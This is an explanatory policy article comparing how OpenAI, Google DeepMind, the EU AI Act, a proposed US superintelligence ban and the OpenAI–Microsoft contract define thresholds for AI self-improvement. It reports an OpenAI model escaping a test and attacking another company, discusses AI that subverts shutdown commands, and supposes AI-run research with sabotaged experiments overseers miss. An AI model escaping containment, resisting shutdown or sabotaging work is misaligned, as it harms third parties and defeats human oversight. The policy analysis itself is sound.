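OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it still bases its approach to severe risks on its Preparedness Framework, which has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either by a superhuman AI research scientist or by a lasting fivefold acceleration, in which a generation of progress that took about 20 weeks in 2024 takes four weeks.

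OpenAI's Critical threshold applies only after the acceleration has lasted several months. In three months at five times the old pace, OpenAI would already have made 15 months' worth of progress. The factor of five is also far above Anthropic's factor of two. If OpenAI were accelerating as much as METR thinks Anthropic is, it would be close to Anthropic's threshold but far from its own.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company can't release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. The framework calls for OpenAI to halt development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the company for not having specified this. It also notes that in OpenAI's safety report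 on GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category that no outside organisation had evaluated. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.5 was below High.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's policy sets separate levels for acceleration and automation. AI reaches the acceleration level once developers have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. An earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration. The September version omits that figure, which gives the company more room to decide what counts. In February 2026, the company reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached neither level.

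The safeguards include strong protection against theft of the model. According to ConductAtlas, a website that summarises company policies, a governance body must also approve a safety case before general release. A safety case is a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind has extended this approach to large deployments inside the company, according to a passage quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering. This matters for self-improvement because a model can speed up its developer's research long before any customer uses it.

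In April 2026 Google DeepMind added lower "tracked" levels in some areas to spot potential risks sooner. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the change but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

### The EU's definition of a general-purpose model

The EU's AI Act uses generality as a threshold, so it can apply to a model that has never contributed to AI research. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can form part of many different products.

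The definition requires breadth and competence but not learning or transfer. A released model with fixed parameters can meet it, and so could a model whose training on each task did not improve its performance on the others. The product with fifty specialist programs would probably not meet it, but only because the definition applies to a single model and the product is a collection of models.

The Act does mention learning elsewhere, in its rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause serious harm across the EU. These models have extra obligations. When the European Commission decides whether a model belongs in this group, it can consider how well the model adapts to learn new tasks, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use. The first criterion is closer to the transfer-based definition, though a model could learn new tasks without help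 from earlier ones.

Officials can't easily measure "significant generality", so they use training compute as a substitute. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. By the usual approximation, a model with 10 billion parameters passes that threshold after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, though its developer can contest this.

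The guidelines use compute as a first test but allow exceptions in both directions, based on the written definition. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if it took 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, because it does too few kinds of task. A model trained with fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations can still qualify if it is general enough.

Fixed compute thresholds become less reliable as algorithms improve. California's law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to McCandlish, most of the year's Claude models were trained with less, so some very capable models may fall below California's threshold, even if nearly all exceed the EU's.

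The Act's definition also leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A company could use an unreleased model to design its successor and argue that the rules for general-purpose models don't yet apply. Breadth is therefore a poor trigger for a law about self-improvement, because self-improvement might begin with an unreleased model.

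### Proposed bans in the United States

In September 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar proposed a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI. It has not become law, and they announced it before releasing the full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

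Most people use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but under the bill's first definition an AI only has to match people. The summary doesn't specify which people or how many tasks. The leading models may already qualify if the comparison is with an average adult, since they write, translate and program better than most people, but they don't qualify if it is with an expert in every field.

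The second definition resembles that of prepotent AI, because it is about taking power away from humanity. It doesn't require generality, so it could cover a system that was exceptionally good at manipulating governments and poor at everything else. But, as with prepotence, it would be very hard to test safely whether a system meets the definition.

The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, even if they are not yet superintelligent. Common Dreams reports that the ban would cover programs able to subvert shutdown commands. That criterion could identify a real danger before a system reaches general intelligence. It could also cover a harmless program that restarts after a crash, unless the law distinguishes automatic recovery from resistance to a person trying to turn the system off.

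Besides the ban, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, describes the regulator as a cabinet-level agency. A pause wouldn't depend on a definition of self-improvement, because it could stop a company from improving its models whether people or AI did the research.

A narrower proposal would ban recursive self-improvement (RSI). In November, *Reason* magazine reported that Casar considered such a ban a priority for the next Congress. Its effect would depend on how Congress defined the term. The ban would cover much of the work at every leading AI company if RSI means AI helping people build better AI, but it would cover no known system if RSI means AI designing and building its successor without people.

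### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft once used AGI as a threshold. Their 2019 agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology, excluding AGI, and let OpenAI's board decide when the company had achieved it. The Information later reported that the two companies had agreed in 2023 to define AGI as a system able to generate $100 billion in profits. Profits are easier to verify than general intelligence, but a narrow product that sold well might meet this definition.

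In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement of AGI, and that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did. Another amendment in April 2026 removed that condition. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 whatever its technology achieves, up to a total limit, and Microsoft's licence lasts until 2032. When OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September, the payments no longer depended on whether AGI had been achieved.

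### Testing the wordings on AI-assisted coding

Suppose coding agents write nine-tenths of a developer's code. Its engineers get twice as much done, and its models improve 1.3 times as fast as before. People still choose the experiments and judge the results. The thresholds and proposals would treat this company very differently:

| Rule | Does it apply? | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|
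| Anthropic: AI could replace all research staff | No, because people still direct the research | Only with access to the company's models, staff and costs |
| Anthropic: progress at double the pace | No, because 1.3 is well below 2 | Partly, from public test scores, but finding the cause requires internal data |
| OpenAI: High | Arguably, since a good coding agent does much of an engineer's job | Hardly, because it requires a comparison with how OpenAI's staff worked in 2024 |
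| OpenAI: Critical | No | Partly, from the dates and scores of new models |
| Google DeepMind: substantial acceleration | Unclear, because the wording gives no figure | Partly, but people could disagree about what is substantial |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the company releases a general-purpose model, whether or not anyone codes with it | Yes, if the developer discloses its compute |
| US bill: human performance on many tasks | Possibly, because of what else the model can do | Yes, once the law specifies the tasks and the people |
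| Casar's proposed ban on RSI | Depends on the definition | Depends on the definition |

Compute is the easiest threshold to check, because developers can record it during training and outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. But it measures the resources used to train a model, not what the model is used for or achieves. A smaller model could make an important discovery about training algorithms while one well above the EU's threshold is used only for routine translation.

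Thresholds for self-improvement address the process people worry about, but companies hold most of the evidence about whether they have crossed them. Even a well-worded threshold is of limited use to the public if only the company can tell whether it has been crossed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's February report relied on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey. METR's later assessment drew on much more internal data, but redactions kept most of the key evidence from the public.

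Outsiders can struggle to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, even when the evidence is dramatic. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test and attacked another company, and experts disagreed about whether it had crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking. Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said that if it hadn't, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked. After testing a newer model, OpenAI later announced that it could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability. People will probably find it even harder to agree on whether AI caused half of a company's progress.

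Thresholds based on acceleration can also miss a loss of human oversight. Suppose AI takes over nearly all of a company's research, but progress stays at its old pace because the remaining problems are harder. Anthropic's second condition would not be met, and its first might not be either if the company still needed a few people. Yet those people might no longer understand how the new models worked, and they might not notice a sabotaged experiment.

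Congress could instead regulate something inspectors can check in a data centre's logs, such as whether AI systems start large training runs without a person's approval. Engineers could keep using coding agents under such a rule. But a company could comply by having an employee approve every run without understanding any of them, so inspectors would also need to ask the employee what each run was for.
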